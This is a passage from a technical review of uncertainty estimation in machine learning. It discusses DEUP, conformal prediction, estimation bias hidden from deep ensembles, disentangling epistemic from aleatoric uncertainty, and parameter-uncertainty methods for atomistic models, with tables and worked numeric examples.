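Several of the original experiments involved searching for the highest point of an unknown function with few evaluations. On a ten-dimensional test function with many local peaks, starting from 20 points, the search with DEUP consistently reached the highest peak, while the same search with an ordinary Gaussian process got stuck on lower ones. This comparison used only three runs. A reinforcement learning agent also learned to balance a pole faster with DEUP than with dropout or an ensemble-based method.

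A test on cancer drugs is more informative about the estimates themselves. The task was to predict how well pairs of drugs work together, using 1,385 examples split into 40% for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing. Lahlou and colleagues compared the predicted uncertainty with the actual errors and counted how many outcomes fell inside the intervals meant to contain 68% of them.

| Method | Correlation with actual error | Coverage of 68% intervals | Interval width |
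|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.30 | 10.8% | 3.4 |
| Network with a Gaussian-process output | 0.12 | 15.2% | 3.5 |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36.1% | 13.1 |

DEUP was clearly the best, but its intervals still covered only about half as many outcomes as they should have. Missing noise cannot explain the shortfall, because this test used no noise estimate and the intervals were therefore supposed to include all of the error.

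DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction also reports an image experiment, in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was given photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. The rank correlation between the uncertainty estimate and the actual loss on these photographs was 0.43 for DEUP and 0.38 for a deep ensemble. The two methods were equally good at telling the house numbers from the CIFAR-10 images. DEUP's error predictor was trained using a classifier that had seen only eight of the ten classes, with the other two serving as unfamiliar inputs. An error predictor that received only the image did worse than the ensemble, with a correlation of about 0.35. One that received the density, the variance and the indicator for training points reached 0.43, but the variance feature alone gave 0.38. In this experiment, DEUP mostly refined existing signals of unfamiliarity.

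### Later tests

In 2026, Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods on 312 simulated tasks. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known distributions, which let them calculate their averaged version of excess risk exactly. The rank correlation between this averaged risk and a method's epistemic estimate ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and DEUP and an evidential network had the lowest correlations. Every method's estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the excess risk, including DEUP's, which is meant to measure excess risk.

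They tested a basic version of DEUP. Its error predictor learned from the 20% of the training data that the main network had not used, and it did not receive the density and variance features that Lahlou and colleagues had found so important. The tasks had no repeated measurements, so the noise estimate was the same for every input. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a ranking, so the supposedly epistemic score ranked inputs by their predicted total error. This is a serious weakness when the noise varies, as it did in three of the four noise settings. But the methods ranked almost the same in all four, so the poor noise estimate is unlikely to fully explain DEUP's poor results. The results are strong evidence against using basic DEUP on small tabular datasets, and weaker evidence against the full method.

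Learning from squared errors also takes a lot of data, because individual squared errors vary so much. With Gaussian noise, the average of n of them has a relative standard error of √(2/n). Fifty held-out points near an input estimate the local error to within about 20%, which is more than enough to detect a bias of 2 when the noise variance is 0.25. But it would take about 1,250 nearby points to put an excess risk of 0.02 two standard errors above zero, even if the noise variance were known exactly. An error predictor can pool information from distant points, but only by assuming that the error changes smoothly between them. If a large error affects 1% of a region, a smooth error predictor will spread it over the whole region and predict a small error everywhere, and DEUP does not measure this bias in the error predictor.

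Even a perfect estimate of excess risk would not suit every purpose. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used image datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of their labels as the true probabilities. They could then calculate excess risk directly and use it to choose images for active learning. Choosing by excess risk was generally no better than choosing at random on a group of scientific and nature image datasets, and sometimes worse. It did beat random choice on photographs of faces, where the task was to judge age. Choosing by standard scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally worked better than choosing by excess risk on both.

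This is because excess risk measures the current error at one input, while the value of a new label depends on how much it improves predictions everywhere. A model may get a strange image badly wrong and still learn nothing from its label that helps with other images. Lahlou and colleagues promoted DEUP mainly for learners that choose their own data, so the finding is a problem for that use, although their search experiments had a different goal.

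A more basic problem is that a fixed error predictor is a function of the input, so it gives the same answer for the same input even if the outcomes have changed. Sanderink (2026) proved in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* that if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, no way of pooling scores that are fixed functions of the input can detect the change better than chance.

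In an experiment with CIFAR images, Sanderink measured detection by the probability that a changed batch would score higher than an unchanged one. This was 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but exactly 0.5, which is chance, when only the labels had changed. In simulated stock trading, pooled error predictions were also close to chance at identifying bad days, at about 0.55, while monitoring how well recent rankings had turned out gave 0.72. A user who relies on an error predictor therefore has to keep collecting outcomes after deployment.

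### Guaranteeing the total error instead

Someone deciding whether to act on a prediction may not care why it could be wrong. In the earlier example of an underfitted ensemble, the total variance of 4.29 was a good error bar even though the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty was badly misleading. From this point of view, the sensible response to the dispute over systematic error is to stop dividing the uncertainty and make sure the total is right.

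Conformal prediction measures prediction error directly, without assuming that the model is correct. Its simplest version sets the width of an interval from the model's errors on held-out data. Suppose the absolute errors on nine held-out points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the chance that it is the largest is one in ten. The interval "prediction ± 1.6" therefore contains the outcome at least 90% of the time. With 99 held-out errors, the 90th smallest would give the same guarantee. Lahlou and colleagues note that the method works on top of an existing model and needs no special training. Bias in the model makes the intervals wider, but they still contain the outcome at least as often as stated.

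But the 90% coverage is an average over all inputs and over the choice of held-out data, so it can be much lower for some inputs. Suppose the prediction is unbiased for 90% of inputs and 2 too low for the other 10%, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 throughout. With plenty of held-out data, the conformal interval is the prediction ± 1.30. This interval contains 99% of outcomes for the unbiased inputs but only 8% for the biased ones, which averages to 90%.

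One solution is to use the error predictor to set the width. The user divides each held-out error by its predicted size, finds the 90% point of these ratios, and multiplies it by the predicted size of the new case's error. If the regions are known in advance, the user can also calibrate each one separately. In the example, assuming the error predictor has learned the root-mean-square error in each region, the results are:

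| Method | Interval and coverage without bias | Interval and coverage with a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | ± 1.30, 99% | ± 1.30, 8% |
| Width scaled by predicted error | ± 0.80, 89% | ± 3.29, over 99% |
| Separate calibration in each region | ± 0.82, 90% | ± 2.64, 90% |

Scaling intervals by predicted error combines the strengths of the two approaches. The average coverage guarantee holds even if the error predictor is poor, provided the user calibrates on data that neither model has trained on. If the predictor is good, coverage is also reasonable in each region. Sanderink reports that this scaling reduced the spread in coverage between groups of cases from 20.2% to 4.4%, though none of eight planned ways of using the interval widths in trading improved returns.

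But if the error predictor doesn't detect the biased region, coverage there drops back to 8%. Calibrating groups separately avoids this only for groups that someone has defined and has enough data for. With finite data and continuous inputs, no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every individual input unless it makes assumptions about the data or gives uselessly wide intervals.

The user also cannot tell from the scaled interval of ± 3.29 what to do about the error. A region with a bias of 2 and a region with very noisy outcomes could have equally wide intervals, but a better model would help only in the first. The purpose of separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty was to distinguish these cases.

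The average guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. If half of the new cases, instead of a tenth, come from the biased region, the intervals of ± 1.30 cover only 54% of outcomes. The scaled intervals would still work, because the error predictor was trained on cases from both regions. Neither kind of interval has a guarantee for inputs unlike any in the held-out data, or if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

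## How large systematic error is in flexible networks

These remedies are not worth much effort if flexible networks have little systematic error. Huang and colleagues expect approximation error to be negligible in very wide networks, but estimation bias remains, and theory does not determine its size. Measuring it requires knowing the true function, so researchers either simulate data from a function they have chosen or approximate the true function with a model trained on far more data than the models under test.

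### Retraining a network hundreds of times

The main tool is the reference distribution, the spread of predictions after actually retraining on many datasets and many seeds. Juergens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, used one to check the epistemic uncertainty that evidential networks report. Jiménez and colleagues vary both the training data and the seed, which lets them divide the variance in two:

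total variance = average over datasets of the variance across seeds + variance across datasets of the average over seeds

The first term is the procedural variance and the second is the data variance. Suppose two datasets and two seeds give these predictions for one input:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average | Variance across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| Dataset B | 10.8 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 0.04 |

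The procedural variance is 0.04. The data variance is the variance of the two averages, 0.25, so the total is 0.29. Someone who trains a deep ensemble on dataset A alone has only the first row and reports 0.04. Training more members only adds columns to that row. If the true mean is 12, the squared bias is (12 − 10.5)² = 2.25, and nothing in the table reflects it.

### A curve that networks flatten

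Jiménez and colleagues simulated data with a single input x. The true curve is a sine wave that oscillates very quickly at small x and slowly at large x, and the noise has variance x⁴. The noise is therefore almost zero where the curve is hardest to fit, so if a network estimates substantial noise there, the cause must be a poor fit.

For the reference distribution, they drew 20 datasets of each size and trained ten networks on each dataset, giving 200 networks per size. They then ran eight uncertainty methods on the same problem. Besides the methods described earlier, these included a bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on its own resample of the data, and two other ways of approximating a posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained network, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples of the weights.

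The table gives averages over the test inputs for training sets of 100 and 500 points. The bias columns contain the square of the average bias that Jiménez and colleagues report.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 points | Squared average bias, 100 points | Epistemic variance, 500 points | Squared average bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
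| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Variational Bayes | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |

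Jiménez and colleagues find that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimates, but they compare quantities in different units. The bias is in the units of the outcome and the estimates are variances, in squared units, so the bias has to be squared for a fair comparison. For the deep ensemble at 100 points, the unsquared bias of 0.147 is 21 times the epistemic variance of 0.007, but the squared bias is only about three times the variance. At 500 points, the bias is 0.100 and the variance is 0.004, so the squared bias is 2.5 times the variance. The squared bias still exceeds the epistemic estimate for most methods, five of the eight at 100 points and six at 500, though only just for variational Bayes.

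These ratios are probably much too low, because the paper averages the bias over the test inputs before it is squared, and the square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares. The table's heading defines the bias as a signed gap. If signed gaps were averaged, positive and negative gaps on an oscillating curve would partly cancel. Even if Jiménez and colleagues averaged the sizes of the gaps, squaring that average can considerably understate the mean squared bias. A flat line through a sine wave of height 1 is off by 0.64 on average, which squares to 0.41, but its mean squared error is 0.5. The difference is larger when the bias is concentrated in a few places. A network could have an average bias of 0.147 by flattening the curve at 23% of the inputs and fitting it perfectly elsewhere. Its mean squared bias would then be 0.115, about 16 times the deep ensemble's epistemic variance.

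How the bias compares with the full variance across datasets and seeds is less clear. At 100 points, the squared average bias of the reference networks is about a sixth of their variance, but assuming a flattened curve, it would be about 1.6 times the variance. The published averages are compatible with either ratio. They show only that the bias exceeded the deep ensemble's variance estimate, which was 17% of the full variance at 100 points and 31% at 500.

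The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are exceptions because their estimates are so large that they exceed the squared bias. Jiménez and colleagues describe the estimates of the more data-hungry Bayesian methods as more careful and realistic, which is generous given that a variance of 4.2 implies a standard deviation of about 2 for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's noise estimates were also badly wrong.

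The deep ensemble's average error in estimating the noise fell from 0.235 with 100 data points to 0.122 with 500. The improvement came mainly from the right-hand side, where the curve is easy to fit. On the left, the ensemble kept overestimating the noise while its estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell.

### How far the result depends on the curve and the training

The curve is about as hard for a neural network as a one-dimensional problem can be. Paplhám and colleagues, who reused the example, write the function as sin(0.2/(x + 0.16)³). This version makes about six full swings between x = 0 and x = 0.1, but only two thirds of a swing between 0.2 and 1. If 100 training points were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about ten would fall below 0.1, which is fewer than two per swing. No method could recover the curve from so few points without knowing its form in advance. With 500 points there would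 be about eight per swing and hardly any noise, so a good fit should be possible. The flattening that remains at 500 points is therefore better evidence about networks than the flattening at 100.

It is also evidence about estimation bias specifically. The networks had four hidden layers of 100 units each, or roughly 31,000 parameters, which is plenty to represent a few swings, but training did not produce such a fit.

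Some of the measured bias may come from particular training choices. Averaging over seeds does not move the centre of the predictions, so a deep ensemble and the reference networks should have the same bias if their members train in the same way. Jiménez and colleagues used the same architecture and learning rate for both, yet at 100 points the ensemble's bias was 0.147 and that of the reference networks was 0.084. Training time may explain the difference, since the reference networks always trained for 500 passes through the data while the ensembles trained for 50, 250 or 500. Another possible reason is that the ensemble's figure comes from only five runs, so it may still contain some data variance. Either way, 0.147 can't be taken as the bias of networks in general.

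Spread and error also differ on less extreme problems. Wizgall and colleagues simulated tasks whose true functions come from Gaussian processes, tree models and Bayesian neural networks, none of which they chose for being impossible to fit. For squared loss, their averaged excess risk is the posterior variance plus a "deployment gap", the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average plausible function. Most methods followed the variance more closely than the excess risk, which could not have happened if the gap were negligible, because the two would then be nearly equal. However, the gap includes chance error from that one training run as well as bias.

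The two methods closest to the truth in that benchmark were variational latent Gaussian processes and spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes. The second puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network whose layers are constrained to keep different inputs apart. Their good results suggest that the choice of method matters even when bias is present.

Paplhám and colleagues' tests on real images give a rough upper limit on the bias, because they measure excess risk (the error beyond the noise) without separating bias from variance. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image, excess risk made up 69% of the networks' expected log loss. On a group of scientific and nature image datasets, the median share was 59% when the networks trained on one label per image and 37% when they trained on the full distribution of labels. So flexible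 networks can have a lot of excess risk, and changing the training labels can remove much of it.

### Taxi trips in New York

Jiménez and colleagues also built a reference distribution from real data, 1.2 million taxi trips in New York in 2016. The networks predicted the logarithm of a trip's duration from 14 variables. The researchers split the training data into 100 separate subsets of 12,067 trips, instead of simulating new datasets, and trained five networks on each. Each uncertainty method then got 1% of the training data, about the size of one subset. This is a good use of a large dataset because the subsets are different samples of real trips.

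The paper's table lists each method's epistemic variance and its distance from the reference, but not the reference values. Calculating them from any row gives a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 is procedural variance and the remaining 0.0033 is data variance. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, which is 86% of the procedural variance and 64% of the total. This is close to what the theory predicts for an ensemble whose members share a dataset.

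Jiménez and colleagues write that the ensemble falls short on about 80% of the test trips, but a figure caption implies 70%. Five seeds per subset are also few for estimating a variance. If they divided by five instead of four when calculating it, their estimate of the procedural part is a fifth too low on average. Correcting this would give 0.012 for the procedural part and only 0.0009 for the data part.

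The taxi data are much less informative about bias, because nobody knows the true mean duration of a trip. To approximate the true noise, Jiménez and colleagues trained five networks on the full training set and averaged their predicted variances, which gave 0.1218. On the logarithmic scale, this corresponds to durations that typically vary by a factor of about 1.4. The deep ensemble, trained on 1% of the data, predicted 0.1222. The difference is only 0.0004, which appears to strongly support the usual split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

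But the networks used to estimate the "true" noise are of the same general kind as the ones being tested. If both sets smooth over a rush-hour peak, both variance heads learn the noise plus the squared error at the peak, and the comparison shows no difference. The experiment can detect only bias that disappears when a network is trained on a hundred times as much data. The 0.0004 is also a difference between two averages, so overestimates on some trips can cancel underestimates on others. Jiménez and colleagues found larger discrepancies where the networks were less accurate, although their measure of bias there is also an estimate.

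The taxi experiment seems to confirm what a deep ensemble leaves out of the variance, but it does not measure the bias that would remain with all the data. An ensemble trained on about 12,000 trips, 1% of the data, had almost the same average noise estimate as one trained on 1.2 million, which weakens any claim that the severe leakage in the synthetic example is typical.

### Seeds and data in image and text classifiers

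If the seed accounts for most of the variance, a deep ensemble misses less of it than the argument about shared data suggests. Jain and Bates measured the seed's contribution for classifiers in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. Lacking fresh datasets, they used the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by randomly reweighting the one available dataset. They trained an ensemble on each reweighted version and split the mutual information into parts due to the seeds and the reweighting. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 versions.

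They then fitted straight lines to the results for individual test points. The first two columns of numbers below are the slopes of those lines, and the last column is derived from them.

| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's estimate relative to seed part | Implied share of the total that the ensemble reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
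| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| AG News, 120,000 news articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| ISIC, 900 images of skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The seed part dominated in every task, and the ensemble's estimates ranked the test points in almost the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. The data part was relatively largest for the skin lesions. The tiny dataset could explain this, but so could the network's use of features from a pretrained model, which left fewer weights dependent on the seed. On CIFAR-10, cutting the dataset to 5% of its size raised the data part only from 0.11 to 0.21. Switching to a bootstrap that resamples whole images, and so leaves some out entirely, had a similar effect, raising it to 0.24.

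Training a larger ensemble does not change a model's bias, while collecting more data often reduces it. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may be a better way to reduce a model's uncertainty than more data, but this follows only if variance is all that matters. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, single networks were right 83% of the time and the ensemble of 25 was right 89% of the time. Adding more members would remove almost none of the remaining errors, because averaging 25 networks has already removed 96% of the procedural variance. The networks had trained for only 15 passes through the data, so some of those errors may come from underfitting.

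Their theory does not cover bias, by design. They prove that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as data accumulates, but the proof assumes that the model class contains the true model, which they acknowledge can be doubtful for deep networks. Even if that assumption held, the bootstrap would miss an error shared by all its predictions, because it measures how predictions change when the data are reweighted.

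Larger models may widen the gap between spread and bias. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that epistemic estimates collapse as models grow, and proposed that a large network already behaves somewhat like an ensemble. In an explicit ensemble, if each of the five members is the average of ten networks, the procedural variance between members falls to a tenth. The spread of the earlier ensemble would drop from 0.02 to 0.002, but its bias would still be 2.

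### Whether the two estimates carry different information

Another test of the split is whether the two estimates differ in practice. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared 18 methods on ImageNet. For the twelve that produce a second-order distribution, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. The researchers concluded that the formulas hardly capture two different kinds of uncertainty.

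Some of this correlation comes from the arithmetic of classification. With two classes and small disagreements, a formula that Jain and Bates derive for large datasets reduces to

mutual information ≈ variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the probability of one class and the result is in natural-log units. Networks compute log-odds before converting them to probabilities. If the members' log-odds vary by the same amount s² at every input, the variance of the probability is about p²(1 − p)²s², and the mutual information is about p(1 − p)s²/2. It is highest at 50% and falls towards certainty, exactly as entropy does. The two estimates would then rank all inputs identically, even though the members' log-odds were equally uncertain everywhere.

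Noise and ignorance can also be correlated in reality. Mucsányi and colleagues accepted this for ImageNet, where ambiguous photographs are underrepresented in the training data, but they put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. Paplhám and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, where they could calculate the true noise and the true excess risk of each prediction. Estimates of the two that correlate just as strongly on CIFAR-10 may therefore be right. In the same study, the true correlation on scientific and nature images was at most 0.62.

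A correlation between the estimates is thus poor evidence for or against hidden bias. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) propose a better test in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. It checks whether each estimate is unaffected by the other kind of uncertainty. The epistemic estimates of a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed, but its aleatoric estimates failed. Bias leaking into the aleatoric estimates would produce this pattern, though the test does not identify the cause.

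They also found that fine-tuned models behave differently from models trained from scratch. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports one case where the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the noise was 0.312 for a network trained from scratch and 0.985 for a pretrained one. A good result for a network trained from scratch may therefore not carry over to pretrained networks, which are now the usual starting point.

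A lower correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates can be misleading. Mucsányi and colleagues got it down to 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. That distance is useful for spotting unfamiliar images, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, where a shared error may be just as serious. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 for a network trained with Bayes by Backprop, and a lower one after the researchers removed the samples with the highest total uncertainty. They took the drop as a sign that the estimates hold distinct information, but it is weak evidence, because restricting the range of two related quantities usually lowers their correlation anyway.

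A more promising approach gives the two estimates different training targets. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of parameters on reducible prediction error and another on label ambiguity. The correlation between the estimates fell substantially on five benchmarks, and the predictions did not get worse. The epistemic estimate also responded more to actual errors and the aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between annotators, which is more convincing than the lower correlation alone.

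Paplhám and colleagues tested whether using two estimates improves decisions. A model that can refuse to answer might have to limit both its total error and its excess risk. They prove that the best rule refuses when a weighted sum of the true noise and the true excess risk is too high, so good separate estimates should beat any single score whenever the two rank inputs differently. On most of the datasets, true excess risk and true total risk rank inputs so similarly that the test can't show whether two estimates help. On the two datasets where the rankings clearly differ, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible rule than using its better estimate alone.

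## Whether data can separate systematic error from noise

The experiments that measured bias and noise separately used either a known function or dozens of labels per image. Most datasets have only one outcome for each input, and bias and noise can then be impossible to tell apart.

Suppose a researcher records outcomes of +1 or −1 at 300 random inputs x between 0 and 1. The outcomes may come from a fair coin, or from a fixed function that switches sign a million times over that range. Either way, the recorded outcomes show no pattern, and a smooth model fitted to them predicts about 0 with a variance of about 1. This is correct for the coin, but for the function the true noise is zero and the whole variance of 1 is squared bias. Retrained models would predict nearly the same thing, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero in both cases.

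Better uncertainty formulas cannot help, because nothing in the 300 outcomes would lead a smooth model to treat the function and the coin differently. Measuring each input twice would help distinguish them. The function always gives the same sign both times, whereas a coin does so half the time, so the chance of a coin giving ten matching pairs in a row is 1 in 1,024.

### What breaks the tie

Repeated measurements are the most direct solution because they show, without a model, how much the outcome varies while the recorded input stays the same. But a scale that reads 2 kg too high will do so every time, so repeats can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The input also has to be exactly the same, because in the example, moving x by one millionth flips the sign.

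Without repeats, an analyst can treat neighbouring inputs as repeats, which assumes that the true function is smooth. With 300 inputs between 0 and 1, the average gap is about 0.003, and the function switches sign more than 3,000 times in a gap of that size. The analyst would conclude that the outcomes came from a coin, whether or not they did. That conclusion depends on the smoothness assumption, because the data alone cannot distinguish the coin from the function.

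Sometimes even repeated measurements can't separate systematic error from noise. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) reconstruct a function that describes how quarks share a proton's momentum. Each measurement reflects a smoothed version of this function, so rapid wiggles in it barely affect the data, however often the measurement is repeated. They point out that any solution and its uncertainty therefore depend on prior assumptions.

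Elmer and colleagues' problem has another advantage, which is that the size of the noise and its correlation across 248 measurements are known from the experiment and don't have to be estimated from the residuals of a fit. If a thermometer has a noise variance of 0.01 and a model's residuals have a variance of 1, the instrument can't be responsible for the other 0.99, though real variation in temperature that the inputs don't explain still could be. They also generated artificial data from a known function, both without noise and with noise of the experiment's size. Methods that recovered the function about equally well reported markedly different uncertainties, partly because they treated the measurement noise differently.

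A richer model can also show that apparent noise is systematic error, but it can't show that the outcomes are random. Suppose someone has a list of a million rapidly alternating functions that might explain the outcomes. If the outcomes were coin flips, about one function would match the first 20 by luck, but the chance that any would match the first 40 would be about one in a million. A match on 40 outcomes would therefore be very strong evidence that they follow a function. If no function on the list matches, the outcomes may be random, or the right function may not be on the list.

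### Energies without noise

Atomic simulation largely avoids the problem of separating systematic error from noise, because the networks are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations that give nearly the same energy every time. Any substantial noise the networks predict is therefore model error.

*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which Busk and colleagues call the learned variance aleatoric even when it reflects a model's inability to fit the data, and treat it as something more data typically can't reduce.

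An October 2026 experiment by Tolloso and colleagues is good evidence against the second part of that reading. They compared the two-stage ensembles described earlier, which are pretrained on energies that take less computation, with ensembles trained only on the more accurate energies. In both, the variance heads learned roughly the size of the squared training errors nearby. For a typical low-energy arrangement, the aleatoric term made up about 72% of the reported variance without pretraining and 63% with it. Pretraining raised the epistemic share, but the aleatoric share stayed above half in every energy range they examined, even though the energies contained no noise.

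They then used each estimate to choose 500 new higher-energy arrangements to label. Choosing by the aleatoric term reduced error more than random choice did, which would not be expected if the term measured noise. In the pretrained ensembles, it did as well as the epistemic term. Their error started at about 59 meV per atom and fell by 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom more than with random choice. Without pretraining, the advantage was 0.8 to 1.6 meV per atom, and the epistemic term worked best. The gains are modest and came largely from favouring the highest energies, where the models were weakest, but they show that the supposedly irreducible aleatoric term pointed to errors that new data could reduce.

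The next table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the actual squared error.

| Test arrangements | Aleatoric, no pretraining | Epistemic, no pretraining | Total, no pretraining | Aleatoric, pretrained | Epistemic, pretrained | Total, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar molecules | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar molecules | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
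| Low energy | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Higher energy | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Total uncertainty predicted error best on every test, though not by much. Even a perfect variance estimate would not reach a correlation of 1 with the actual error, because a prediction with a large expected error can turn out right by chance.

Ranking errors is easier than predicting their size. On higher-energy arrangements, the pretrained ensembles' squared error was roughly 14 times the epistemic estimate and four times the total uncertainty estimate. The factor of 14 does not measure bias alone, because deep ensembles also miss data variance. Recalibrating the total estimate on held-out low-energy arrangements increased the second ratio from roughly four to roughly nine. The recalibration was fitted to smaller errors than those at higher energies and could not extend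 to them.

Tolloso and colleagues trace the shortfall to the variance heads with a short piece of algebra. For any ensemble and a noise-free target,

total estimate − squared error of the average prediction = (aleatoric estimate − average squared error of the members) + 2 × epistemic estimate

In the earlier ensemble, whose members predicted about 10 when the truth was 12, the members' average squared error was 4.02. If the target had no noise and the variance heads had learned that value, the total variance would have been 4.04, slightly above the 4.00 squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction. A total that is too low therefore means that the variance heads underestimated their own members' errors. A user who discarded the "aleatoric" term because the data contain no noise would lose the only part of the estimate that can reflect a shared error.

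The study covers one dataset and one kind of ensemble, and it predicts only energies, although simulations also need forces. The pretrained ensembles were trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching from energies that take little compute to accurate ones.

The way total error grows with system size can also reveal shared errors. Grasselli and colleagues describe a study of simulated water by Kellner and Ceriotti, in which the difference between the average predicted energy and the average reference energy grew roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. The remaining error grew with the square root of that number, as it would if local errors partly cancelled. At these rates, a system a hundred times larger would have about 100 times as much of the first error and about 10 times as much of the second.

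### Making every calculation reproducible

If all the error is model error, it can be represented as uncertainty in the model's parameters. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) presents a regression method for this case. The method requires nearly noise-free data, a model that can't fit every data point at once, and far more data points than parameters. Under these conditions, an ordinary Bayesian posterior shrinks to almost zero width around the best available fit.

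The analysis uses the same objective as the predictively oriented posterior, which scores the averaged prediction, and lets the assumed noise go to zero. Each candidate setting of the parameters then allows almost no deviation from its own prediction. If no candidate reproduces a given training point, the probability of that point falls toward zero and the loss grows without limit. A usable distribution over parameters must therefore include, for every training point, some parameters that reproduce it exactly.

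For a model that is linear in its parameters, the method has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data by least squares.
2. For each training point, find the parameters that reproduce that point exactly while fitting the rest of the data as well as possible.
3. Draw the smallest box in parameter space that contains all of these fits, with its sides along the main directions in which they vary.
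4. Sample parameters evenly from the box and use the range of their predictions as the bounds.

Step 2 sounds expensive, since it requires a separate fit for every data point, but each one is a simple correction to the first fit:

corrected parameters = least-squares parameters + (error at the point / h) × A F

The leverage h = FᵀAF measures how unusual the point's features are, where F is the list of those features and A is the inverse of the matrix of their average products over the data. Training takes about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian linear regression. Swinburne and Perez also tried using the corrected fits in place of the box, but these underestimated the typical size of the errors.

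For example, suppose the true function is x², the model is a line through the origin, y = θx, and the training points are at x = 1, 2 and 3. Least squares gives a slope of 2.57. The slopes that fit each point exactly are 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the box of slopes is the interval from 1 to 3. At x = 2.5, the bounds run from 2.5 to 7.5 and contain the true value, 6.25. At x = 4, they run from 4 to 12 and miss the true value, 16. The bounds cover the model's errors on its training data, but they are not guaranteed to cover its errors on other inputs.

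### Tests on tungsten and a general-purpose network

Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues tested the method on tungsten in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025). They trained a linear model on 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components, then sampled 500 versions of it from the box. The reference value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces.

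Any bounds will contain the reference value if they are wide enough, so their width matters too. In Swinburne and Perez's 2024 tungsten test, the method predicted an average error only 23% larger than the actual one. The 2025 results varied more. Perez and colleagues calculated properties not in the training data, including the energies of 13 crystal structures, five kinds of defect and 11 surfaces, and the bounds contained the reference value every time. The error was on average 19% of the width of the bounds for the crystal energies but under 5% for the surfaces, so the surface bounds would have contained the reference values even for a much worse model.

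Putting the uncertainty into the parameters helps because it carries through to such derived properties. The energy of a defect is the difference in energy between two simulations, one with the defect and one without. If a model overestimates both by the same amount, the difference is still right. An error predictor that gives each simulation its own error bar can't account for this. Calculating the difference with each of the 500 sampled models does, because any error a model makes in both simulations cancels.

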